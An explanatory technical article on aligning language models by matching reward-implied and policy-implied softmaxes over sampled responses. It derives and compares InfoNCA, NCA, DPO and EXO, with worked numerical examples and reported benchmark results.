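# Softmax probability matching over multiple sampled responses for language model alignment

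## What does it mean to match two softmaxes over sampled responses?

Softmax probability matching is a family of methods for aligning a language model, which means adjusting an already fluent model so that its answers are closer to what people want. For each prompt, the training data contain K responses, each with a numerical reward. A softmax turns K numbers s_1, …, s_K into K probabilities exp(s_i)/Σ_j exp(s_j). One softmax converts the rewards into a distribution over the K responses. Another produces a second distribution from K numbers computed from the model, which measure how much more likely training has made each response. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the two distributions match.

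*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He et al., 2024) derives one version of this idea, InfoNCA, from contrastive learning. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) derives another, EXO, from the objective that reinforcement learning already used for alignment. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) later applied the idea to reinforcement learning on responses the model has just generated.

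### Rewards, and a penalty for drifting

Alignment usually begins with a model already trained to imitate a set of good answers. This model is the reference policy, π_ref. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here an action is a whole response. For a prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the model writes response y. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the word pieces a model emits one at a time. The policy in training, π_θ, starts as a copy of π_ref.

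The rewards r(x,y) often come from a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers build it by collecting human comparisons between pairs of responses and fitting the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y_1 to y_2 is σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Chen and colleagues instead used ratings from 0 to 10 by GPT-4, and Qu and colleagues mostly used automatic, rule-based checks of the outcome.

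Pure reward maximisation would drive the policy towards whichever responses score highest, including ones unlike anything in the reward model's own training data. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from the reference policy. For each prompt, training maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

with the expectation over responses from π_θ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)), is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and β > 0 sets the price per unit of it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

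This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E[log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β].

Now fold the reward into the denominator, together with whatever constant Z(x) makes the result a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π_θ ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π_θ, the minimum occurs when the KL term is zero, which means π_θ = π*.

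This π* is the tilted target. Each extra β of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to the others, by e. With β = 0.1, if one response scores half a point above another, the ratio of their probabilities is e^5, or about 148, times what it was under the reference policy. A response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability under π*. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, state the result as a projection, in which maximising the penalised reward is the same as finding the policy closest, in KL, to the exponentially tilted reference. Alignment under this objective therefore already meant matching one distribution to another, and Ji and colleagues built EXO on that interpretation.

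### The constant that nobody can compute

The partition function Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. It is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses from π_ref, so one could estimate it by sampling, but rare, high-reward responses dominate the average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a usable estimate takes roughly 10^40 samples when rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1.

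Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

If Z(x) were known, training could fit each response's log-ratio to its reward by regression. Without Z(x), the reward of a single response does not determine what its probability should be.

The way out is that Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt. Subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another and the last term drops out, which Rafailov and colleagues exploited for pairs and for full rankings. A softmax achieves this for K responses at once, because adding a constant c to every score leaves it unchanged:

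exp(s_i + c) / Σ_j exp(s_j + c) = e^c·exp(s_i) / (e^c·Σ_j exp(s_j)) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

If c is the log Z(x) term, a sum over K numbers replaces the sum over all possible text. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a squared distance also works in place of the softmaxes, if one first subtracts from each score the average of the others.

Because the constant cancels, the loss depends only on differences within the candidate set, the K responses to one prompt. The loss therefore doesn't fix the overall level of their probabilities, which can all fall together as long as their relative sizes are right. Chen and colleagues observed such falls during training, even for the preferred response. With a perfect fit on every possible response, the level would no longer be free, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the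 constant.

Other methods keep Z(x) and calculate or estimate it. Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile among the rewards of reference responses, which makes Z(x) exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1). *FlowRL* (2025) learns Z(x) alongside the policy. *GFlowRL* (2026) drops the learned version as a source of noise and estimates Z(x) from the sampled group instead.

### Two distributions, two temperatures

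In the simplest setting the candidate set y_1, …, y_K consists of K independent samples from π_ref. The reward-implied softmax is

p_r(i) = exp(r_i/β_r) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β_r),

and the policy-implied softmax is

p_θ(i) = exp(β_π·ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(β_π·ℓ_j), where ℓ_i = log(π_θ(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)).

π_ref appears only in the second formula because it cancels from the first: dividing the tilted target by the reference policy leaves exp(r/β)/Z(x). Both softmaxes rank responses by movement away from the reference policy, the first by how far each probability should move and the second by how far it has moved. The reference policy also enters through the sampling, since responses it gives higher probability are sampled more often. Jiao and colleagues prove a closely related result for bounded rewards. If we draw N responses from π_ref and pick one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), the distribution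 of the pick approaches the tilted target as N grows.

The reward temperature β_r sets how sharp the labels are. Adding a constant to every reward leaves a softmax unchanged, but rescaling the rewards can change it a lot. Kaddour compares scores of (1, 0, −1) with (100, 0, −100). At a temperature of 1, the first triple gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the second puts nearly all the probability on the top response, even though the ranking is the same. Kaddour therefore standardises scores within each group. The other temperature, β_π, is strictly an inverse temperature because it multiplies the log-ratios. It sets how far apart they must be to produce given probabilities.

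Suppose now that the fit is perfect on every candidate set. Then β_π·log(π_θ/π_ref) equals r/β_r plus some constant for the prompt, and dividing through by β_π gives

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/(β_π·β_r)).

This is the tilted target with effective temperature β = β_π·β_r. Ji and colleagues treat two familiar methods as the extremes of a range of settings with the same product. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, has β_r = 1 and β_π = β, while PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this objective, has β_r = β and β_π = 1.

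In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the two temperatures are α and β, and the effective temperature is αβ. Their theorem gives the target a temperature of α alone, which is right only when β = 1. The difference is large at their default settings, where α and β are both 0.01 and the effective temperature is 0.0001. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 10, a perfect fit would turn a one-point advantage in reward into a factor of e^10000 in relative probability. No training run comes close to that factor, so at these settings the effective temperature describes a limit that training moves toward without reaching.

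### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to compare the softmaxes. The forward KL puts the target first, KL(p_r ‖ p_θ), and the reverse KL puts the policy first, KL(p_θ ‖ p_r). Minimising the forward KL is the same as minimising the cross-entropy −Σ_i p_r(i)·log p_θ(i), the ordinary loss for training a classifier, because the two differ only by the entropy of p_r, which training does not change. The forward KL grows large when the policy gives almost no probability to a response that has probability under the target, and the reverse KL grows large when the target gives almost no probability to a response that has probability under the policy.

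Both divergences are zero only when p_θ = p_r, so the choice between them matters when the model cannot reach the target or has not reached it yet. The same definitions apply over all responses, with π* and π_θ in place of the two softmaxes, and the penalised objective above minimises the reverse KL over all responses. Names differ between papers. Sun and colleagues, for example, call the divergence with the target first "backward".

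### A candidate set of four

Take four responses with invented rewards which, after division by β_r, are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials sum to 11.475.

| Response | r/β_r | exp(r/β_r) | Reward-implied softmax | Policy-implied softmax before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | 0.25 |
| y_2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | 0.25 |
| y_3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | 0.25 |
| y_4 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | 0.25 |

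Before training, π_θ equals π_ref, so every log-ratio is zero and the policy-implied softmax is uniform over the four responses, regardless of how likely each one is. On this candidate set, the forward KL is about 0.44 nats and the reverse KL is about 0.55 nats.

Kaddour and Qu et al. both show that the slope of the forward KL with respect to the i-th score in the policy's softmax is p_θ(i) − p_r(i). The first training step therefore pushes y_1 up and the other three down, including the second-best answer, y_2, whose target of 0.237 is slightly below its starting probability of 0.25. With the same data and target, the reverse KL first pushes y_2 up. In Qu et al.'s formula, the first push is proportional to each scaled reward minus the group's mean of 0.5, and y_2's scaled reward is 1.

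For an exact match, β_π times the log-ratio must fall by 1 from each response to the next. If β_π = 1, the odds of y_1 against y_2 must be e times their value under the reference policy. If β_π = 0.1, they must be e^10, or about 22,000, times that value.

### Two responses and a hard label

DPO is the smallest case. The data record only that someone preferred a response y_w to another, y_l. Set K = 2 and replace the reward-implied softmax with a hard label, 1 for y_w and 0 for y_l. A softmax over two scores is the logistic function of their difference, so the cross-entropy becomes

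L_DPO = −log σ( β·log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss differently, by substituting the expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues recovered it from InfoNCA by setting K = 2 and letting the reward temperature go to zero.

A hard label omits how strongly one response is preferred to another. In the four-response example, the soft labels would be 0.73 and 0.27 between y_1 and y_2, and 0.95 and 0.05 between y_1 and y_4. A single recorded preference gives 1 and 0 for either pair. No finite gap in log-ratios produces a probability of exactly 1, so the loss on a hard-labeled pair keeps falling as the gap widens.

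### Where the methods part ways

Methods that follow this scheme differ in their labels and in the divergence they use on the candidate set. The labels may be a single winner (as in DPO), a softmax of numerical rewards (as in InfoNCA and EXO), or a ranking. Ranking losses are based on the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeated softmax choices among the remaining responses. The divergence may be the forward KL, as in InfoNCA, or the reverse KL, as in EXO.

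The responses may come from the reference policy, a fixed dataset of other models' responses, or the policy in training. Sampling from the policy in training can change the target as well as the data. Qu and colleagues measure log-ratios against the recent snapshot of the policy that produced the samples, and they set the penalty for diverging from the original reference policy to zero. In their idealised analysis, each round then tilts the previous round's policy, so the policy approaches pure reward maximisation instead of settling at a fixed tilted target.

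## How does InfoNCA turn scalar rewards into a classification problem?

InfoNCA trains the policy to identify which of K responses to a prompt came from the tilted target distribution. The rewards determine the best possible prediction, and the loss measures how far the policy's prediction is from it. Statisticians devised classification problems of this kind before anyone used them to align language models, because they needed a way around partition functions they could not compute.

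### Telling data from noise

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, dealt with models that give every data point a positive score but lack the constant that would turn scores into probabilities. Maximum likelihood cannot learn that constant as one more parameter, because scaling up all the scores raises the likelihood of the data without limit. Noise contrastive estimation (NCE) instead mixes the data with samples from a known noise distribution and trains a classifier to separate the two. If half the mixture is data, the probability that a point u is data is

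p_data(u) / (p_data(u) + p_noise(u)) = σ(log p_data(u) − log p_noise(u)).

The best classifier therefore gives the ratio of the two densities, and multiplying it by the known noise density gives the data density, including its normalizing constant. In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012), the same two researchers proved that the true density is the only optimum, as long as the noise can produce anything that the data can. They recommended noise that is easy to sample, has a computable density and resembles the data. In language model alignment, the reference policy is a natural choice by all three criteria.

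van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, changed the task from "data or noise?" to "which of these N is the data?" In their speech experiments, a network encodes the recording so far and picks out its true continuation from a set that also contains N − 1 other clips. The probability that a given clip is the true one is its density ratio, p(clip | context)/p(clip), divided by the sum of the ratios for all N. InfoNCE is the cross-entropy loss for this classification. Its best scores are proportional to the density ratio whatever the value of N, and any factor common to all the candidates cancels.

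### From the guessing game to a loss

Chen and colleagues apply InfoNCE to responses. Draw one response from π*, the tilted target with temperature β_r, draw the other K − 1 from π_ref, and shuffle. Let ν be the position of the response from π*. Given ν, the probability of the whole set is

π*(y_ν|x)·Π_{i≠ν} π_ref(y_i|x) = [π*(y_ν|x)/π_ref(y_ν|x)]·Π_i π_ref(y_i|x).

The last product is the same for every ν, and every position is equally likely in advance. Since π*/π_ref is exp(r/β_r)/Z(x), Bayes' rule then gives

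P(ν | x, y_1, …, y_K) = [π*(y_ν|x)/π_ref(y_ν|x)] / Σ_j [π*(y_j|x)/π_ref(y_j|x)] = exp(r_ν/β_r) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β_r).

π_ref and Z(x) cancel, leaving the reward-implied softmax p_r, which gives each response's probability of being the one from the tilted target. In the earlier example with scaled rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, that probability is 64% for y_1.

The policy's prediction has the same form. If each response has a score s_θ(x,y) and the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(s_θ), then the predicted probability for position i is p_θ(i), the softmax of the K scores. Maximum likelihood training minimises the average of −log p_θ(ν) over many rounds of the game.

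Playing the game requires samples from π*, which nobody has. But a set in the game is exp(r_ν/β_r)/Z(x) times as likely as it would be if all K responses came from π_ref, so one can sample everything from π_ref and use that factor as a weight:

−E[ (1/K)·Σ_i (exp(r_i/β_r)/Z(x))·log p_θ(i) ], with y_1, …, y_K drawn from π_ref.

The partition function has come back, this time as part of a weight. Chen and colleagues replace it with the average of exp(r_j/β_r) over the candidate set, which gives every candidate set the same total weight. They then define the score as β_π·log(π_θ/π_ref), as in DPO, and the loss becomes

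L_InfoNCA = −Σ_i p_r(i)·log p_θ(i).

Computing the loss requires K rewards and the log-probability of each response under two models. With soft labels, the loss never reaches zero. Its minimum is the entropy of p_r, which is about 0.95 nats in the four-response example.

### The limit of hard labels

As β_r goes to zero, the label of every response below the top one also goes to zero, because its weight relative to the top response is exp((r_i − r_max)/β_r). With K = 2, only the winner's term remains, which gives the DPO loss. With more responses, the loss in this limit compares one winner with K − 1 others. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) derives the same loss from the multinomial logit, a standard economic model of choosing one item from several. *STAIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complex instructions, also uses this form and reports better results with several rejected responses than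 with one.

InfoNCA's default settings are already close to this limit. At a reward temperature of 0.01, a response that scores half a point higher than another on a 10-point scale gets e^50 times its probability in the label, so the labels are soft only when responses tie.

Hard labels can carry graded information if many people vote on the same pair. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, show that at DPO's optimum, the odds between two responses equal the reference odds times the vote odds raised to the power 1/β. A 73% majority therefore has the same effect on the optimum as a soft label of 0.73. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the model has to pool this information across similar prompts.

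Rejected responses also have a statistical role in this game. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, treat them as samples for estimating a normalising constant, and DPO as the case with only one sample. They recommend training against "hard negatives", the responses that the current policy scores highly, because these contribute most to the constant's gradient.

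### What one training step does

The slope of the loss with respect to each score is p_θ(i) − p_r(i), as before, and each score contains β_π·log π_θ. The coefficient on a response's log-probability is therefore β_π·(p_θ(i) − p_r(i)). When it is negative, training pushes that response's log-probability up. In the four-response example, the values of p_θ(i) − p_r(i) at the start of training are −0.39, +0.01, +0.16 and +0.22.

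The slight downward push on y_2 soon reverses. Suppose p_θ has moved to 0.4 for y_1 and 0.2 for each of the others. The coefficient for y_2 is now 0.2 − 0.237, or about −0.04, so training pushes y_2 up as well. With hard labels, the coefficients start at −0.75 for y_1 and +0.25 for each of the others, and training always pushes y_2 down, even though it is the second-best answer.

In every case the coefficients sum to zero, so the loss exerts no force on the overall level of the scores.

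### Why the best response can become less likely

With β_π = 1 in the same example, log-ratios of 1, 0, −1 and −2 fit the rewards perfectly, and so do −3, −4, −5 and −6. In the second case, y_1 has only 5% of its original probability, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the candidate set. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the two-response version as a problem with two unknown probabilities and only one equation.

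One reason the preferred response can become less likely is that all responses share the same parameters, so a step that lowers the probability of one response can also lower that of another. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, and the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to |g_w|² − g_w·g_l. If g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the preferred response's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one's by −3. Both responses become less likely, but the loss still falls because the gap between their log-probabilities widens by 2.

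This is most likely when the two responses are similar. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a theorem to that effect for DPO. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single gradient step on a preferred response also raised the likelihood of close paraphrases of it. In the same way, lowering the likelihood of a rejected response would also lower the likelihood of a preferred response that resembles it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls the problem critical and links it to pairs that are similar by the model's own measures.

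Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, attribute more of the drop in the example responses' probabilities to the loss. They argue that forgetting tends to lower these probabilities because earlier training made the responses far more likely than arbitrary text. Once the gap within a pair is wide, DPO's gradient is close to zero, so nothing raises them again. They also show that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible pairs, contains a term that does not depend on the preference labels and keeps the policy near the reference. When computed only on the labeled pairs, that term no longer constrains the overall level of the responses' probabilities. Their method restores the constraint by adding one artificial "hyper response" that represents all other text and whose probability is one minus the labeled responses' total.

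Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give the most precise account of how far the fall can go. They consider a flawed version of the usual objective, in which the KL penalty is summed only over responses in the dataset, and prove that it leads to exactly the same DPO loss as the proper version. The flawed objective places no penalty on text outside the dataset, so the spare probability goes to the best response there, with reward r_out. For a response in the dataset whose probability is t times its reference value, the optimum then satisfies

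β·(log t + 1) = r − r_out.

If r_out is at least as high as r, then t is at most 1/e, so every such response in the dataset, preferred or not, loses at least 63% of its probability. The assumption is mild because a dataset contains a tiny share of all possible responses. The same algebra works for a softmax over K responses. The theorem shows that the loss does not penalize this solution, but it doesn't prove that DPO training ends up there.

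Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces the KL penalty with one that gets stronger on a response as that response becomes less likely. On Reddit summaries with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it reduced the fall and performed about as well as DPO.

### NCA: judging one response at a time

Chen and colleagues' own remedy returns to the original form of NCE. Draw a single response, with equal chances from π* or from π_ref, and ask which it was. The answer is

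P(from π* | x, y) = π*(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) + π*(y|x)) = σ(r(x,y)/β_r − log Z(x)).

There are no other candidates, so Z(x) does not cancel. NCA makes the score absorb it. The policy is now equal to π_ref·exp(s_θ), where for InfoNCA it was only proportional, and its guess is σ(s_θ). Maximum likelihood, with the same reweighting and the same estimate of Z(x) as before, gives

L_NCA = −Σ_i [ p_r(i)·log σ(s_i) + (1/K)·log σ(−s_i) ].

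The first term pushes each score up in proportion to its label, and the second pushes every score down equally. They balance when s_i = log(K·p_r(i)). In the four-response example, the balance points are 0.95, −0.05, −1.05 and −2.05. The gaps between them match InfoNCA's target gaps, but the scores' absolute level is also fixed. The best candidate's label is always at least 1/K, so its balance point is never below zero.

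The table compares the gradients of the two losses with respect to the scores at the start of training and after all four scores have dropped to 3 below their balance points.

| Response | InfoNCA, start | NCA, start | InfoNCA, after the drop | NCA, after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | −0.39 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.54 |
| y_2 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | −0.21 |
| y_3 | +0.16 | +0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |
| y_4 | +0.22 | +0.11 | 0 | −0.03 |

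At the start, NCA's gradient is exactly half of InfoNCA's, so any spillover between similar responses affects both losses in the same way. The losses differ once the scores have fallen. InfoNCA is then at its minimum and has zero gradient, while NCA still pushes all four responses up, the best one most strongly.

For a pair with a hard label, with scores s_w for the preferred response and s_l for the rejected one, the NCA loss is

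−log σ(s_w) − ½·log σ(−s_w) − ½·log σ(−s_l).

Under NCA, the preferred response's implicit reward balances at log 2. At β_π = 0.1, this means the response is 2^10, or about 1,000, times as probable as under the reference model. DPO has no finite stopping point for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' implicit rewards. NCA still sets no lower bound on the rejected response's implicit reward.

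Fixing the level of the scores weakens the theoretical guarantee. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, proved that multi-way classification recovers the right distribution for any number of noise samples, even if the normalising constant varies between inputs. Binary classification has that guarantee only when the scores are already normalised, which for NCA means that exp(s) must average 1 over responses from π_ref. This holds automatically at β_π = 1, where exp(s) equals π_θ/π_ref. At β_π below 1, exp(s) is a fractional power of that ratio, and by Jensen's inequality its average is below 1 for any policy other than π_ref. The exact solution in NCA's optimality theorem is therefore unattainable at the β_π values of 0.01 and 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used, so the case for NCA has to rest on experiments.

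It is also unclear whether the best candidate's probability should always rise. Suppose that rewards under the reference policy follow a standard normal distribution and the tilted target has a temperature of 0.1. Then log Z(x) is 50, and a response one standard deviation above the mean, which is about what the best of four samples scores, has a log-ratio of 10 − 50 = −40 under the exact target. Only responses more than five standard deviations above the mean should become more likely. NCA's guarantee for the best candidate comes from estimating Z(x) within the candidate set. This keeps the policy close to good answers in the data, which may well be wiser than pursuing rare ones, but it is a different aim from matching the tilted target.

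### Results on reasoning tasks

Staying close to the data should matter most when the preferred response is a correct solution. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024 on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for mathematics, coding and other reasoning. InfoNCA is the same as DPO when applied to pairs, so they compared DPO with NCA. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average score over eight benchmarks rose from 24.5 before alignment to 25.5 with DPO and 35.7 with NCA. On the larger Mixtral 8×7B, the average fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO but rose to 57.9 with NCA. The likelihood of preferred responses fell during DPO training and rose during NCA training.

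Nearly all of NCA's ten-point average lead over DPO with the 7B model comes from three sets of school-level word problems, GSM-Plus, SVAMP and ASDiv. On SVAMP, NCA scored 65.3 and DPO 34.1. Across the other five benchmarks, the two methods were within half a point of each other on average, and DPO scored higher on the coding test HumanEval (31.7 to 26.8). NCA's lead with the 8×7B model is spread across more benchmarks and includes 15 points on HumanEval.

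Chen and colleagues attribute NCA's advantage to the rising likelihoods. That is plausible, but the losses also differ in other ways, and both were run with the same β_π of 0.1, which may not suit them equally. They suggest NCA for reasoning and think DPO may be better for general instruction-following, where the data contain preferences but no definitive answers.

Later gains from NCA have been smaller. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models with NCA on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose by between 0.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. At the smallest size, NCA scored 36.0 and SimPO, a pairwise loss without a reference policy, scored 36.6, but NCA's results varied by about 0.6 between random seeds. The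 study did not include DPO, and its models were already much better at mathematics than the 7B model of 2024, so these results don't show whether the earlier gap still holds.

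## How does EXO derive its reverse-KL loss?

EXO (efficient exact optimisation) compares the same two softmaxes as InfoNCA, but with the KL divergence reversed. Chen and colleagues derived InfoNCA from a classification problem, whereas Ji and colleagues derived EXO from the penalised reward objective. They looked for a loss on K sampled responses whose gradient points in the same direction as the objective's.

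### Reward maximisation as a distance

For one prompt, write J(π) for the penalised objective, E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The derivation of the tilted target turned the maximisation of J into the minimisation of KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Multiplying that expression by −β recovers J:

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

This equality holds for every policy. The tilted target's score is β·log Z(x), and any other policy's score is lower by β times that policy's reverse KL to the target, taken over all responses.

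For example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, and let β = 1.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | J(π) | KL(π ‖ π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Always the best response | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Tilted target | 1.49 | 0.44 | 1.05 | 0 |

In each row, the last two columns add up to 1.05, which is log Z(x). Always giving the best response earns the most reward, but the penalty cancels most of the gain. The penalty and the distance to the target are different divergences. As the policy moves from the reference to the target, the penalty rises from zero to 0.44 while the distance falls from 0.55 to zero.

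Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) drew this distinction before EXO existed, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference policy as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and the tilted target as the posterior. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimising the reverse KL to it. Rafailov and colleagues also gave the derivation step by step in an appendix. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that others had used the equivalence for analysis, and they add a practical loss based on it.

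### Splitting the penalty between policy and reward

Before building the loss, Ji and colleagues generalise the objective. They apply it to a blend of the policy in training and the reference policy:

π̃_θ(y|x) ∝ π_θ(y|x)^β_π · π_ref(y|x)^(1−β_π).

Up to a constant, the log-probability of the blend π̃_θ is a weighted average of the log-probabilities of π_θ and π_ref, with weights β_π and 1 − β_π. Training maximises the blend's expected reward minus β_r·KL(π̃_θ ‖ π_ref), where β_π·β_r = β. By the equality above, this is equivalent to minimising KL(π̃_θ ‖ π*_r), where π*_r is the reference policy tilted by the reward at temperature β_r.

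If the blend reaches this target, π_θ equals the tilted target at the effective temperature β, however β is split. At PPO's end of the range, β_π = 1 and the blend is just π_θ. At DPO's end, β_π = β.

The split doesn't change the optimum when the target is realizable. Otherwise, each split minimises a different divergence. For example, training with β_π = 0.5 optimises π_θ to give the best blend, although people will use π_θ itself.

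Ji and colleagues tested four ways of splitting β = 0.05 into β_π and β_r on a dialogue task. GPT-4 compared EXO's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. EXO won 52.0% of the comparisons at β_π = 1, 60.0% at 0.5, 59.5% at 0.1 and 57.5% at 0.05. Ji and colleagues recommend a moderate β_π and a low β_r, such as 0.5 and 0.1. But GPT-4 judged answers to only 100 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points, and the ranking of the splits may be due to chance. The win rate measured by the reward model on 512 prompts rose steadily as β_π fell, from 84.8% at β_π = 1 to 88.4% at 0.05. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that a small β_π makes it easier to over-optimise the reward model.

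### From all responses to K of them

The reverse KL is an average over responses drawn from the policy. Sampling text is a discrete step that gradients cannot pass through, so reinforcement learning has to estimate the gradient indirectly from the rewards of samples, and these estimates are noisy. Ji and colleagues avoid this by averaging over responses from the reference policy. Define two ratios,

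ρ(y) = π̃_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and w(y) = π*_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β_r)/Z(x),

where Z(x) is the partition function at temperature β_r. Weighting each reference response by ρ leaves the divergence unchanged:

KL(π̃_θ ‖ π*_r) = E[ρ(y)·log(ρ(y)/w(y))], with y drawn from π_ref.

The model's parameters now appear only inside ρ, so ordinary backpropagation works. One can also generate and score all the responses before training begins.

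Two constants are still out of reach. One is Z(x), inside w. The other is the blend's own normaliser, inside ρ, which is also a sum over all possible text unless β_π = 1. But ρ and w are ratios of probability distributions to π_ref, so each averages exactly 1 over responses from π_ref. That suggests dividing each by its sum over the candidate set, which makes both constants cancel:

ρ(y_i)/Σ_j ρ(y_j) = p_θ(i) and w(y_i)/Σ_j w(y_j) = p_r(i).

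These self-normalised weights are the policy-implied and reward-implied softmaxes. Putting them in place of ρ and w gives the EXO loss for one candidate set,

L_EXO = Σ_i p_θ(i)·log(p_θ(i)/p_r(i)) = KL(p_θ ‖ p_r).

*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the recipe to all f-divergences. An f-divergence between p and q is the average of f(p/q) under q, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. With p_θ as p and p_r as q, f(u) = u·log u gives EXO and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL of InfoNCA. Han and colleagues use "forward" and "reverse" the other way round, so EXO is the forward case in their paper.

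### What "exact" covers

The justification for the name is Theorem 3.2 of the EXO paper. As K tends to infinity, for any parameters θ,

∇L_EXO = ∇KL(π̃_θ ‖ π*_r) = −(1/β_r)·∇J_r(π̃_θ),

averaged over prompts, where J_r is the objective with penalty β_r. A step that lowers the EXO loss therefore raises the penalised reward.

When K is infinite, EXO's gradient matches that of the reward objective for any parameters, including those of a model that is halfway through training or can't represent the optimal policy. DPO's derivation substitutes the formula for the optimal policy into a model of preferences, so its connection to the reward objective is guaranteed only at the optimum. Ji and colleagues also prove that the soft-label version of DPO with K responses, which has the same form as InfoNCA, leads to the forward KL as K goes to infinity.

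The proof needs infinite K for one step, where it makes two substitutions:

Σ_j ρ(y_j) = K and Σ_j exp(r_j/β_r) = K·Z(x).

Then p_θ(i) becomes ρ(y_i)/K and p_r(i) becomes w(y_i)/K. The factors of 1/K inside the logarithm cancel, and the loss becomes the average of ρ·log(ρ/w) over the K responses. The expected value of that average is the divergence over all responses.

Both substitutions rely on the law of large numbers, so they are exact only in the limit of infinite K. Ji and colleagues call the underlying estimates unbiased, and each sum does have the right average at any K. But the loss uses the sums as denominators and inside logarithms, which can make its own average wrong at finite K. The theorem of Han and colleagues for general f-divergences also requires infinite K. To get close to that limit with normally distributed rewards and a temperature of 0.1, the second sum would need something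 like the 10^40 responses that Matrenok and colleagues calculated for Z(x).

The first substitution also hides the problem of falling probabilities, which EXO shares with InfoNCA. The log-ratios of −3, −4, −5 and −6 from the earlier example give an EXO loss of zero, but the four ratios sum to 0.08 instead of the 4 assumed in the proof.

"Exact" therefore describes the limit of the loss, but Ji and colleagues used K = 4 or 8 in their experiments. Their main comparisons also set β_π to 0.1 or 0.5, where the theorem applies to the blend. It applies to the original objective for π_θ only when β_π = 1. The theorem also takes the reward model as given, so a policy can follow the objective exactly and still exploit the reward model's mistakes.

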